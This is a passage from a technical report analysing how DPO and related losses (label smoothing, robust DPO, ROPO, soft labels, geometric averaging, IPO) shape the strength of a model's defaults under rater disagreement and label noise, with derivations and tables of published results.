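$$\langle S_w,S_l\rangle-\lVert S_w\rVert^2,$$

and their theory predicts more displacement for higher scores. They tested it on UltraFeedback, a dataset of answers that GPT-4 has rated. At each of five levels of similarity they took 512 pairs and ran DPO on those pairs alone. The more similar the pairs, the further the preferred answers' probability fell, in every model they tried. On the least similar pairs it rose. Displacement is therefore not a law of DPO, and much of it depends on which answers a developer puts side by side.

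Razin and colleagues showed that this can weaken a default that somebody wanted. They took two chat models that already refused most unsafe requests, sampled two answers to each prompt from SORRY-Bench, a set of unsafe prompts, and labelled refusals as better than compliance. For more than 70% of the prompts, both answers were refusals, and a reward model picked the better one. After DPO, the models complied more often. The refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with similar drops on prompts held out from training.

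Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest similarity scores (here adjusted for length) prevented the drop. Training on more varied answers from other models, labeled by human raters, also prevented it.

Some loss of probability is unavoidable, and it need not be a bad sign. Developers often fine-tune the reference model on the preferred answers first, so these answers resemble samples from the reference model. Averaged over such samples, the change in log-probability is

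$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\left[\ln\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]=-\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,\|\,\pi\big),$$

which is never positive. To the extent that the resemblance holds, any movement away from the reference lowers the average. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, make this argument and check it on summaries of Reddit posts. As the probability of held-out preferred summaries fell, the quality of the model's own summaries first improved and then got worse.

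They also ran an experiment small enough to track every possible answer. A small recurrent network makes three choices in a row with three options each, which gives 27 possible paths. They fine-tuned it on three paths and then ran DPO on a single preference between two of them, with $\beta$ at 0.01, 0.1 and 0.5. A substantial share of the probability moved to a few paths that appeared in no training data. Repeated DPO runs with the same settings left different amounts of probability on the preferred path, as one might expect when many different models have the same loss.

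The simplest model in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* ignores word order. In that model, DPO moves probability toward a text that only repeats the token most over-represented in the preferred answer. Real language models have far more structure, and none of the experiments on them described here ended with a model repeating one word.

### Quality on new prompts rises and then falls

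Reinforcement learning had a related problem before DPO existed. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used one reward model in place of human judgement and trained a second one on its labels. Optimising a language model too hard against the second reward model lowered its score from the first. DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, so it was not obvious that it would have the same problem.

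Rafailov and colleagues trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on 92,000 pairs of Reddit summaries for one epoch, or about 720 steps, at each of seven values of $\beta$. They measured the win rate, which is the share of 256 held-out posts for which GPT-4 preferred the model's summary to a human one. As models moved further from the reference model, the win rate rose to a peak and then declined. With a small $\beta$, most runs peaked after a quarter of the epoch, or about 23,000 pairs, and then got worse. The smallest model showed signs of decline almost immediately, and the largest was the least prone to it.

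The curve that Gao and colleagues had fitted to reinforcement learning also describes these runs. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence from the reference, it is

$$R(d)=d\,(a-b\ln d),$$

where $a$ and $b$ are constants to be fitted. Quality peaks where $\ln d=a/b-1$. A quadratic in $d$ fits about as well, so the data support a hump without saying much about its exact shape.

A developer who watches only the training statistics would miss the point where the win rate peaks. For DPO, Rafailov and colleagues found little or no correlation between the win rate and how accurately the model's log-ratios predicted the labels. Within a single epoch of training a Pythia-2.8B model, Chen and colleagues saw the win rate first rise along with the share of pairs that the model ranked correctly, then fall while that share kept rising. The loss on held-out pairs was still going down as the win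 rate fell.

DPO can still improve a model. In *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, a DPO model beat the fine-tuned model it started from on 64.2% of prompts from a helpfulness dataset and lost on 34.8%, with Gemini 1.0 Ultra as the judge.

### Flipped labels

A more direct way to study label agreement is to keep the prompts and answers fixed and flip some labels at random. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) does this and compares each resulting model with a DPO model trained on clean labels, over two epochs and three runs. On a scale where 50 means the two models are equally good, plain DPO scored 45.9 with 10% of the labels flipped and 34.5 with 30% flipped. Plain DPO was also highly sensitive to label flips in *CompassDPO* (2026), which flips up to 30% of the labels in a safety dataset and tests on clean ones.

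This decline has two possible explanations under the theory. If the model pools the labels of similar prompts, flipped labels have the same effect as disagreement among raters and shrink the optimal gap. With perfect pooling, $\beta h$ would be 2.2 at 10% flips and 0.85 at 30%, so the model would move less far toward the better answers. If the model instead fits each label separately, at 30% flips it would learn to prefer the worse answer on three prompts in ten. Measuring $h$ on the flipped pairs would distinguish the two explanations, because $h$ in the direction of the better answer stays positive under pooling and turns negative under separate fitting.

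### Many models still rank the preferred answer lower

If DPO drove every gap toward infinity, the trained model should give the preferred answer a higher probability than the rejected one on nearly every training pair. Chen and colleagues measured the share of pairs where this holds, which they call ranking accuracy, for a range of open models on six preference datasets. Most of the preference-trained models scored below 60%, while random guessing would score 50%.

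Two model families allow a comparison before and after DPO. These figures are for AlpacaFarm, a dataset with several human votes per pair:

| Model | Ranking accuracy | With probabilities adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|
| Tulu 2 7B, before DPO | 41.9% | 53.2% |
| Tulu 2 7B, after DPO | 42.1% | 53.4% |
| Zephyr 7B, before DPO | 41.5% | 54.5% |
| Zephyr 7B, after DPO | 42.1% | 54.3% |

DPO made almost no difference. The unadjusted figures are below 50% at least partly because raters tend to prefer longer answers, and longer texts have lower probabilities.

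Chen and colleagues compared these results with what perfect optimisation would achieve. They took the raters' votes as the true preference probabilities and applied the formula for the optimum. They did not know every model's $\beta$, so they tried values from 0.01 to 10. The median result for Tulu and Zephyr was 99%, compared with a measured 42%. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the models because four votes give only a rough estimate of $p$. For unanimous pairs, they also had to give the losing answer a share of 0.001 to keep the result finite. These models may also never have trained on AlpacaFarm pairs.

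In the HH-RLHF runs, Chen and colleagues looked at the actual training pairs, which avoids that last problem. At the point of lowest validation loss, DPO had corrected fewer than 10% of the pairs that the reference model ranked wrongly.

This is consistent with the steady growth of $\beta h$ in the same runs, because the two measurements are of different things. Ranking accuracy depends on the sign of the model's log-odds, which are the reference log-odds plus $h$. If the reference log-odds favour the rejected answer by $c$, the ranking flips only once $h$ exceeds $c$. Chen and colleagues express this as a condition on the loss, which must fall to $-\ln\sigma(\beta c)$ or lower. The table applies this condition with $\beta=0.1$ and a starting loss of 0.69. The last column was calculated for this report, using the earlier formula for one pair under plain gradient descent.

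| Reference log-odds against the preferred answer (c) | Loss at which the ranking flips | Training needed |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.47 | 115 |
| 20 | 0.13 | 839 |
| 50 | 0.0067 | 15,000 |
| 100 | 0.000045 | 2,200,000 |

A $c$ of 50 or 100 is not unusual for long answers. Two 200-token texts differ by 50 if one's tokens average 0.25 lower in log-probability. Chen and colleagues found that the pairs that were hard to correct with DPO were substantially longer than the easy ones. Accuracy eventually improved substantially, but only long after the validation loss had begun to rise, and a developer watching that loss would have stopped training by then.

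So low ranking accuracy is evidence that DPO doesn't reach its optimum in normal training, but it isn't evidence against widening gaps. Defaults on short questions can still be strong, because when a reference model is nearly even between "yes" and "no", $c$ is close to zero and a small $h$ is enough to produce a lopsided answer.

### Limits that ordinary runs don't reach

Language models with up to about 8 billion parameters show the growing gap, displacement and the decline in quality within one epoch. The claim that $\beta$ makes no difference has much weaker support. In the one-epoch runs of Rafailov and colleagues, the final distance from the reference clearly depended on $\beta$. *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* trained for longer, about five passes through 30,000 pairs of summaries, and picked the best checkpoint on validation data. The best $\beta$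 was smaller when the longer summary won in a larger share of pairs, which would be strange if $\beta$ had no effect.

The clearest case of DPO putting all probability on the preferred answer at every $\beta$ is still the experiment with three answers, which ran for 18,000 steps. Hu, He and Wipf (2024) prove in *New Desiderata for Direct Preference Optimization* that when no preference probability is 0 or 1, changing $\beta$ does move the DPO solution between the reference model and the single best answer. They check their analysis with Monte Carlo simulations.

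Training a language model is therefore better understood as pushing the gap toward infinity without reaching it. Larger models may deteriorate less, since the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia deteriorated less than the smaller ones, but Rafailov and colleagues lacked the computing power to follow that trend further.

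## Does softening the labels keep defaults moderate?

Unanimous labels widen the log-ratio gap without end because no term in the DPO loss penalises a large gap. Label smoothing adds such a term. It treats every label as if it were wrong with a small fixed probability $\varepsilon$, so a vote for honesty also counts, with weight $\varepsilon$, as a vote for tact:

$$-(1-\varepsilon)\ln\sigma(\beta h)-\varepsilon\ln\sigma(-\beta h).$$

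Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, credit this loss to a 2023 note by Eric Mitchell, a co-author of the original DPO paper, who called it conservative DPO. Its slope in $h$ is $-\beta\,(1-\varepsilon-\sigma(\beta h))$. The slope is negative while $\sigma(\beta h)$ is below $1-\varepsilon$ and positive above it, so the loss has a single minimum at

$$h=\frac{1}{\beta}\ln\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}.$$

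With $\varepsilon=0.1$, unanimous labels behave like a nine-to-one majority, and $\beta h$ stops growing at 2.2. At $\beta=1$, the gap $h$ is 2.2, and a model that starts from an even split advises honesty 90% of the time after training. At $\beta=0.1$, the gap is 22, and a model with the same starting split advises tact about once in 3.5 billion conversations.

Smoothing bounds the preference margin, but a small $\beta$ still amplifies it, as it would the margin from a real majority. Even $\varepsilon=0.4$ gives a 98% default at $\beta=0.1$. To hold the default at 80%, a developer would need $\varepsilon=0.465$, which treats each label as only 53.5% likely to be correct.

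Smoothing also has little effect during a run of ordinary length. In the earlier one-pair model of gradient descent, with $\beta=0.1$, an even split becomes a 99% default after 104 units of training (steps multiplied by learning rate). Smoothing with $\varepsilon=0.1$ raises that to 135. Smoothing does restore the influence of $\beta$, so a developer who chooses $\beta=1$ with the same $\varepsilon$ gets a 90% default however long training lasts.

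The finite target comes from an approximation. If labels flip with probability $\varepsilon$, the probability of seeing a label for honesty is $(1-\varepsilon)\sigma(\beta h)+\varepsilon\sigma(-\beta h)$. Chowdhury and colleagues show that the conservative loss is an upper bound on the negative logarithm of this probability. The probability keeps rising with $h$, so maximizing it directly on unanimous labels would again push the model toward certainty.

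### Smoothing labels and correcting them are different aims

Robust DPO, which Chowdhury and colleagues propose, looks almost the same:

$$\frac{-(1-\varepsilon)\ln\sigma(\beta h)+\varepsilon\ln\sigma(-\beta h)}{1-2\varepsilon}.$$

Apart from the denominator, only one sign has changed, but the change reverses the effect. The new loss is designed to recover the loss that clean labels would have given. A correct label stays the same with probability $1-\varepsilon$ and flips with probability $\varepsilon$, so on average the loss for the correct label gets weight $(1-\varepsilon)^2-\varepsilon^2=1-2\varepsilon$, which the denominator cancels. The loss for the wrong label gets weight $\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)-\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)=0$, which leaves the ordinary DPO loss on clean labels.

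On unanimous labels, the slope is

$$-\beta\left(\sigma(-\beta h)+\frac{\varepsilon}{1-2\varepsilon}\right),$$

which tends to $-\varepsilon\beta/(1-2\varepsilon)$ as the gap widens. With $\varepsilon=0.1$, the push never falls below a fifth of its initial size. Under plain DPO the push fades away, and under smoothing it reaches zero and then reverses. In the one-pair model, robust DPO takes $\beta h$ to 10 with about 1/350 of the training that plain DPO needs.

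This makes sense given the aim. Suppose 90% of the labels favour honesty and a tenth of all labels are known to be wrong. Then the clean labels must have been unanimous, and DPO on unanimous labels has no finite optimum. If $q$ is the share of observed labels for an answer, robust DPO aims for

$$\sigma(\beta h)=\frac{q-\varepsilon}{1-2\varepsilon},$$

and has no finite optimum once $q$ reaches $1-\varepsilon$. Smoothing aims for $\varepsilon+(1-2\varepsilon)q$, or 82% in this example, because it adds imaginary dissent to the real errors.

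Robust DPO needs the true flip rate, which developers can't determine from the labels alone. If 10% of raters disagree with the majority, the labels look the same whether those raters are mistaken or sincerely think tact is kinder. If they are sincere and the developer sets $\varepsilon=0.1$, robust DPO trains the model as if all raters had agreed. The same happens with a sincere minority of 30% at $\varepsilon=0.3$. Setting $\varepsilon$ below the true flip rate has a milder effect, because it only leaves some of the noise uncorrected.

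Chowdhury and colleagues assume a known flip rate $\varepsilon$ in their proofs and suggest tuning it on held-out data in practice. On a dataset of dialogues, they tried values from 0.1 to 0.4 and compared how often the trained model ranked held-out pairs the way the labels did. That measure depends only on the sign of $h$, so it can't show whether a default has become too strong. In their analysis of a simplified, log-linear model, robust DPO also needs roughly $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$ times as many labels as DPO on clean data, or 1.6 times as many at a flip rate of 10% and 25 times as many at 40%.

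### Treating the minority as noise

Another method goes further in the same direction. Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *ROPO*, add the term $\sigma(-\beta h)$ to the DPO loss, with a weight $\alpha$ times that of the DPO term. If a share $q$ of the labels favours an answer, the added term averages

$$q+(1-2q)\,\sigma(\beta h).$$

This is a straight line in $\sigma(\beta h)$, so its minimum is always at one end of the range. Training therefore pushes any majority to certainty, and a pair with 60% agreement ends up in the same place as a unanimous pair. Liang and colleagues count this as an advantage because random label flips at a rate below one half never change which side has the majority.

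They also see the drawback. They keep some of the DPO loss partly because its softer probabilities "could potentially avoid discrimination against minorities". With their main setting of $\alpha=14$, though, not much of that softness survives. Minimising the combined loss for a 60% pair gives $\beta h=2.0$, the margin that DPO would give an 88% majority. (This calculation is not theirs.)

ROPO then discards the 20% of pairs with the highest loss, those whose labels most strongly contradict the model's current ranking. In a test on Reddit summaries, artificially flipped labels made up 60% of the discarded pairs. The other 40% had their original labels, some of which were probably mistakes too, but a filter like this can't distinguish a mistake from an unpopular opinion. If it removed only votes for tact from a 60/40 split in favor of honesty, honesty would have 75% of the remaining votes.

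### Labels that carry a strength

A developer can record how strong each preference is instead of applying one $\varepsilon$ to every pair. A soft label is an estimate $\hat p$ of the probability that one answer in a pair is preferred to the other. It can be the share of raters who chose that answer or a probability from an AI judge. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) uses a large version of PaLM 2, a Google language model, as the judge. The model is given both answers, and its probabilities for the tokens "(1)" and "(2)" are used as the label. These are averaged over both orders of presentation because AI judges tend to favour the answer in a particular position.

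The simplest way to use a soft label is to replace $\varepsilon$ in the smoothed loss with $1-\hat p$. The minimum is then at $\sigma(\beta h)=\hat p$, which is where DPO would settle with very many raters. If $\hat p$ is a good estimate, soft labels therefore solve the problem of a few labels agreeing by chance. But at $\beta=0.1$, they still turn a 60% preference into a 98% default.

Geometric averaging uses $\hat p$ differently. It replaces the probability of each answer with a weighted geometric mean of both, such as $\pi(A)^{\hat p}\,\pi(B)^{1-\hat p}$ for the preferred one. When one takes the log of the ratio, the exponents combine into a single factor, and the loss becomes

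$$-\ln\sigma\big(\beta(2\hat p-1)h\big).$$

The factor $2\hat p-1$ is 0.98 for a 99% pair, 0.2 for a 60% pair and zero for an even one. At the start of training, the gradient from a 60% pair is therefore about a fifth as large as that from a 99% pair. But $A$ is by convention the majority's answer, so no term represents the minority, and the 60% pair's loss keeps falling as long as $h$ grows.

Geometric averaging changes how fast defaults form, but it doesn't always slow those that come from weaker preferences. In the one-pair model at $\beta=0.3$, the value in most of the paper's experiments, a 99% pair becomes a 99% default after 49 units of training, while a 60% pair takes 165 units to reach the same level. At $\beta=1$, the 99% pair takes 98 units and the 60% pair only 61. The 60% pair's smaller factor makes the initial updates smaller, but it also delays the point at which they fade.

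A third approach gives each pair its own target margin. *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* trains $\beta h$ to match the difference between the two answers' rewards under a separate reward model. If that model is accurate, the targets for 60% and 99% pairs are the same as with soft labels. The paper proves that, with sufficiently diverse data, this is equivalent to optimising the usual RLHF objective, so $\beta$ amplifies majorities as it does in RLHF. An overfitted reward model would give margins that are too large, and the language model would learn them.

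A margin can also enter the logistic loss as an offset, $-\ln\sigma(\beta h-\gamma)$, with a larger $\gamma$ for stronger preferences. When every label favours the same answer, this loss keeps falling as the gap $h$ grows, so the offset does not set a target for the gap. At $\beta h=\gamma$, the gradient is still half its maximum size. With $\gamma=4.6$ for a 99% pair and 0.41 for a 60% pair, both gaps grow without limit, and the larger offset keeps the gradient on the 99% pair strong for longer.

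Finally, a developer can multiply each pair's loss by the annotator's confidence. If a pair has its own $h$, this changes how fast $h$ moves in training but not the value that minimizes the loss. If similar prompts share one $h$, the weighting also changes the balance between their labels. For example, the ten prompts about friends' novels have six labels for honesty and four for tact. If the raters who chose tact were half as confident as the others, the effective split is 6 to 2, and honesty's share rises from 60% to 75%. This may be right if confidence reflects knowledge. But if one group of raters just reports higher confidence than another, that group's labels still get more weight in training.

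The table compares where $\beta h$ settles when each pair has many labels. It uses $\varepsilon=0.1$ for smoothing and robust DPO, and $\alpha=14$ for ROPO without its filter. The values follow from the losses and are not published results.

| Method | What it requires | 60% pair | 99% pair | Unanimous pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | labels only | 0.41 | 4.6 | no limit |
| Label smoothing | a chosen ε | 0.32 | 2.1 | 2.2 |
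| Robust DPO | the true flip rate | 0.51 | no limit | no limit |
| ROPO loss | a chosen α | 2.0 | 7.3 | no limit |
| Soft labels | the preference probability | 0.41 | 4.6 | no limit |
| Geometric averaging | the preference probability | no limit | no limit | no limit |
| Matching a reward model | accurate rewards | 0.41 | 4.6 | set by the reward model |
| Confidence weighting, equal weights | comparable confidence ratings | 0.41 | 4.6 | no limit |

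The smallest entry is 0.32, and at $\beta=0.1$ even that turns an even split into a 96% default.

### How good are the soft labels?

The preference probability is itself an estimate. If three raters compare two answers and all choose honesty, their soft label is 1, and the gap still grows without limit. A common remedy in statistics is to add one imaginary vote for each side. Three votes out of three then become four out of five, and the target margin is 1.39. The imaginary votes matter less when there are more raters, so this remedy requires knowing how many raters there were, as well as the share who chose each answer.

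An AI judge avoids the cost of many raters, but its probability expresses how sure one model is, while $p$ is the share of people who would choose the answer. The two can differ widely. If people split 60/40 on a pair and the judge gives 0.95, the target margin is 2.9 instead of 0.41. In *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels*, the judge's labels for the original answer pairs of two common datasets clustered between 0.5 and 0.55 or above 0.95. Getting more labels in between required building new pairs from the preferred answers and answers from PaLM 2.

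They also compared the judge with human raters on 861 pairs of plans for everyday tasks, and the two picked the same winner 81% of the time. The loss assumes that people split 70/30 when the judge gives 0.7, which this level of agreement doesn't show.

### The objection that accurate labels favour poor answers

The same paper argues that fitting the preference probabilities accurately can be a mistake. Its example has 100 possible actions, with a reward that changes linearly across them. The training data distribution has two peaks, near actions 20 and 70, one of them in the low-reward region. The researchers fitted rewards $r$ with three losses and multiplied the data distribution by $e^{r}$ to get each policy. With soft labels in the smoothed loss, the policy's most probable action stayed in the low-reward region. DPO and geometric averaging moved probability to actions with high rewards.

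The paper calls this an objective mismatch. Soft labels teach the model to predict preferences, but a user who receives only the model's most probable answer wants that answer to be good. The paper proposes geometric averaging, which keeps the direction of DPO's push toward the preferred answer but makes the push smaller when the preference is weak.

The example is correct, but its result comes mainly from setting $\beta=1$ rather than from the soft labels. Multiplying by $e^r$ gives the optimal policy at $\beta=1$, where the starting distribution still has a lot of influence. In the example of the friend's novel, when the reference model rarely advised honesty, tact stayed the most probable answer at $\beta=1$ even though most raters preferred honesty. A smaller $\beta$ would change that without distorting the labels. Losses that exaggerate the margin have much the same effect, but nobody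 chooses how much they exaggerate it.

The objection is decisive if the goal is the highest-reward answer, but a developer aiming for a default no stronger than people's agreement wants accurate probabilities.

The two methods also treat even pairs differently. With soft labels of 0.5, the loss pulls $h$ toward zero, which keeps the reference model's odds between the two answers, whether or not those odds were even. The paper says instead that these labels force the two answers' probabilities to be balanced. The pull toward zero can help when training on other prompts starts to widen the gap on an evenly split question, because it counteracts the change. Geometric averaging gives the pair zero weight, so it does not.

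### What the experiments measured

Most experiments on these methods measure the quality of answers. An experiment on film reviews shows the difference between correcting and smoothing most clearly. Chowdhury and colleagues gave GPT-2 Large the first 20 tokens of a review and trained it to continue in a positive tone. A sentiment classifier chose the better of two continuations, and the researchers dropped pairs with nearly equal scores. They then flipped 40% of the labels and trained the model for 1,000 steps on 10,000 pairs.

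On the flipped labels, robust DPO reached an average sentiment score of 0.99, plain DPO 0.88 and smoothing 0.83. DPO on clean labels also scored 0.99. The order fits the theory because, when 60% of the labels are correct, the target for $\sigma(\beta h)$ is 0.6 under DPO and 1 under robust DPO, and would be 0.52 under smoothing with $\varepsilon=0.4$. The strongest default is best in this task because every minority label is an error.

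Smoothing did help when the researchers applied it to a separate reward model and then trained with PPO. The average score rose from 0.78 to 0.87, and the robust correction raised it to 0.94.

On real dialogues from the Anthropic helpful and harmless dataset, with $\varepsilon=0.1$, robust DPO improved the win rate of Llama-2-7B by 51% over the fine-tuned starting model, compared with 46% for DPO and 39% for smoothing. GPT-4 judged the responses. The comparison somewhat favours robust DPO because the researchers chose $\varepsilon$ for that method and reused it for smoothing.

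Liang and colleagues compared more methods on larger models. Each cell gives the win rates in per cent with 0, 20 and 40% of the labels flipped, again judged by GPT-4. The win rates are against text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model, for UltraFeedback and against the dataset's preferred summary for Reddit.

| Model and training data | DPO | Smoothing | Robust DPO | ROPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, UltraFeedback | 91 / 86 / 83 | 76 / 64 / 59 | 87 / 84 / 83 | 91 / 89 / 88 |
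| Llama-2-7B, UltraFeedback | 61 / 56 / 54 | 54 / 55 / 54 | 58 / 57 / 56 | 69 / 69 / 67 |
| Mistral-7B, Reddit | 63 / 57 / 50 | 59 / 57 / 49 | 62 / 54 / 53 | 79 / 78 / 76 |
| Llama-2-7B, Reddit | 57 / 42 / 35 | 52 / 47 / 43 | 55 / 49 / 46 | 79 / 78 / 79 |

Robust DPO loses less than DPO as the noise grows, but it starts lower in every row. The smoothing column is hard to trust because the formula that Liang and colleagues print for it has $\varepsilon$ and $1-\varepsilon$ swapped. If the code contains the same error, it trained the model to prefer the rejected answers, and the column is not evidence about smoothing.

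ROPO's lead has several sources, since the full method also filters pairs and adds new ones. Liang and colleagues measured each part's effect for Mistral-7B on UltraFeedback and described the filter as the most effective. At 40% noise, though, the new loss appears to have helped more, raising the win rate from 82.7% to 86.3% before the filter raised it to 88.1%. With no added noise, the new loss on its own lowered the win rate by 1.4 points.

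The experiments with soft labels used the small PaLM 2-XS and two sizes of Gemma. The table gives win rates against answers from the larger PaLM 2, which also judged the answers and supplied the training labels. In the rows with flips, the labels for a random share of pairs were reversed.

| Model and data | Before preference training | DPO | Soft labels | Geometric averaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
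| PaLM 2-XS, everyday plans | 47.7% | 83.2% | 76.0% | 85.5% |
| The same, 10% flipped | 47.7% | 83.0% | 73.4% | 84.3% |
| The same, 30% flipped | 47.7% | 79.6% | 70.6% | 81.1% |
| Gemma-2B, everyday plans | 35.9% | 57.1% | 50.5% | 60.9% |
| Gemma-7B, everyday plans | 42.6% | 79.6% | 74.3% | 82.6% |
| PaLM 2-XS, helpful dialogue | 62.6% | 86.2% | 83.3% | 88.9% |
| PaLM 2-XS, Reddit summaries | 16.2% | 16.9% | 17.2% | 19.3% |

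Geometric averaging wins every row, but the methods did not all use the same settings. In the PaLM 2-XS runs on plans and dialogue, it used $\beta=0.3$ while DPO and soft labels used 0.1, and each setting had only one training run. Length may also matter, because the judge was instructed to look for complete and informative plans. In the two examples that *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* prints for each method, the plans had 3 and 6 steps with soft labels, 6 and 8 with DPO, and 7 and 11 with geometric averaging.

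These win rates are weak evidence about the strength of defaults, because the models in the soft-label experiments always gave their most probable next token. If an answer is a single token, a method that keeps a default at 60% then produces the same output as one that pushes it to 99.99%, so the difference doesn't affect the win rate.

The gap $\beta h$ is better evidence, and the paper tracked it during training on the plans and on harmless dialogue. It rose sharply under DPO and more modestly under geometric averaging, and training on soft labels changed the model's probabilities less than DPO did. The model trained on soft labels was also the most accurate on average at predicting which of two plans the judge would prefer. DPO's accuracy fell from 94% on pairs like those in training to 62% on pairs that included an answer from GPT-4.

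In another test, closer to real disagreement, the researchers trained PaLM 2-XS on helpfulness and harmlessness labels together. These often conflict because helpfulness labels reward detailed answers and harmlessness labels reward short refusals. Soft labels beat DPO, with win rates of 72.7% against 71.6% on helpfulness and 72.4% against 70.3% on harmlessness. Geometric averaging came first on both, at 74.1% and 73.7%. The differences are small for single runs, but they suggest that the disadvantage of soft labels in the other tests depends on the labels mostly agreeing.

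## Does giving the gap a finite target, as IPO does, solve the problem?

Label smoothing stops the gap from growing by treating the labels as if some annotators had disagreed. Identity preference optimisation (IPO), which Azar and colleagues proposed in their critique of DPO, instead changes the quantity that training maximises.

The derivation starts from an objective that covers both methods. Draw an answer $y$ from the model in training and a rival $y'$ from $\mu$, the distribution that produced the answers in the dataset. Take the probability that a rater prefers $y$, apply some increasing function $\Psi$, average, and subtract the usual penalty:

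$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi,\;y'\sim\mu}\big[\Psi\big(p(y\succ y')\big)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}).$$

If $\Psi$ is the log-odds, $\ln(p/(1-p))$, and the Bradley–Terry model holds, the average of $\Psi$ over rival answers is the reward of $y$ minus a constant, and the objective is the one behind RLHF and DPO. Log-odds have no upper limit, so a unanimous pair can outweigh any finite penalty. IPO uses the identity function, $\Psi(p)=p$, so an answer's reward is its average win rate against the sampled answers and can't exceed 1. A rise from 99% to 99.33% adds about as much in log-odds as a rise from 50% to 60%, but under IPO it adds only a thirtieth as much.

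The objective is still a reward minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence, so it has the same kind of solution as before. Writing $w(y)$ for the win rate of $y$ against $\mu$,

$$h=\frac{w(A)-w(B)}{\beta}.$$

Suppose the dataset contains only the honest and the tactful answer about the novel, in equal numbers, and a share $p$ of raters prefers honesty. Half of the honest answer's rivals are also honest, and it beats those half the time, so $w(A)=\tfrac14+\tfrac p2$. Likewise $w(B)=\tfrac14+\tfrac{1-p}2$. The difference is $p-\tfrac12$, and therefore

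$$h=\frac{2p-1}{2\beta}.$$

With only two answers, this holds even if one of them is much more common in the data.

Win rates are unknown in practice, but Azar and colleagues show that single labels can replace them. Let $I$ be 1 if the rater prefers $y$ to $y'$ and 0 otherwise, and fit $h(y,y')$ to $I/\beta$ by least squares. Each labelled pair enters twice, once in each order. The winning order has a target of $1/\beta$ and the losing order a target of 0, and swapping the answers only changes the sign of $h$, so the pair contributes

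$$\left(h-\frac1\beta\right)^2+h^2=2\left(h-\frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2+\text{constant}.$$

The IPO loss is $(h-\tfrac{1}{2\beta})^2$, so the target for a single label is $h=1/(2\beta)$. If a share $p$ of the labels favours honesty and the rest favour tact, the average loss is lowest at $h=(2p-1)/(2\beta)$, as the objective requires. With more than two answers, the proof also requires the two answers in each pair to be drawn independently from the same distribution. This condition fails if, for example, one answer always comes from a stronger model.

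### How strong the resulting defaults are

The table compares the optimal gap under DPO, smoothing and IPO. The percentages are the resulting defaults when the reference model is evenly split.

| Labels that favour A | β | DPO | Smoothing, ε = 0.1 | IPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1 | 0.41 (60%) | 0.32 (58%) | 0.1 (52%) |
| 60% | 0.1 | 4.1 (98%) | 3.2 (96%) | 1 (73%) |
| 80% | 1 | 1.4 (80%) | 1.0 (74%) | 0.3 (57%) |
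| 80% | 0.1 | 13.9 (99.9999%) | 10.5 (99.997%) | 3 (95%) |
| 100% | 1 | no finite gap | 2.2 (90%) | 0.5 (62%) |
| 100% | 0.1 | no finite gap | 22 (over 99.9999%) | 5 (99.3%) |

IPO has a finite optimum in every row, and at the same $\beta$ its defaults are the weakest of the three. But a finite target can still be extreme, since at $\beta=0.01$ a 60% majority gives $h=10$, a 99.995% default.

Hu and colleagues prove that as $\beta$ falls, IPO's solution moves from the reference model to always giving the single best answer. This holds even when each pair has one label, where DPO's optimum does not depend on the reference model. Neither extreme reproduces the raters' distribution. In a test with three answers that should have had shares of 60%, 30% and 10%, IPO with $\beta=0.00001$ converged to giving the first answer every time.

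For two answers and an even reference, though, an intermediate value, $\beta=0.25$, brings the default close to the raters' split. (This calculation is not a published result.) IPO's target is a straight line in $p$, and at this $\beta$ the line has the same slope as the log-odds curve where opinion is evenly divided. A 60% majority then gives a 60% default, an 80% majority gives 77%, and unanimous labels give 88%. This setting could be a reasonable choice for a developer who wants defaults about as strong as people's agreement but doesn't want a few unanimous labels to produce certainty.

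The trained default no longer matches the raters if the reference model doesn't start evenly split. Suppose it already advises honesty 60% of the time, as often as the raters do. IPO at $\beta=0.25$ adds the same gap as before and raises the default to 69%, as DPO would at $\beta=1$. Hu and colleagues prove more generally that, under fairly mild assumptions, a loss that depends only on the gap and a fixed $\beta$ can't improve the model on prompts the reference model handles badly without making it worse on some that the reference model already handles perfectly.

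### Why equal β does not mean equal practice

Developers tune $\beta$ separately for each loss, so the table does not show how typical DPO and IPO models compare. The formula for IPO's target also varies between sources. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) gives it as $1/\beta$, twice the value in Azar and colleagues' paper, so a $\beta$ of 0.2 in the 2026 formula corresponds to 0.1 here.

The two losses also use $\beta$ differently during training. Kruzhilov (2026), in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*, tabulates their gradients. At the start of training, when $h=0$, the slope has size $\beta/2$ for DPO and $1/\beta$ for IPO. At $\beta=0.1$ that is 0.05 against 10. (Azar and colleagues multiply the IPO loss by $\beta$, which makes the initial slope 1 for every $\beta$.)

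For DPO, this means a smaller $\beta$ doesn't always change the model more. Kruzhilov trained a four-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with plain stochastic gradient descent. Lowering $\beta$ from 0.01 to 0.002 raised the final KL divergence from the reference from 0.54 to 0.83 per token, but at the smallest values the model barely moved. Kruzhilov argues that training effectively stops once the gradient falls below some tolerance, and that with a tiny $\beta$ the gradient is below that tolerance from the start. Adam and similar optimisers hide much of this effect until $\beta$ is very small.

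IPO approaches its target much faster. In the one-pair model of gradient descent, using Azar and colleagues' version of the loss,

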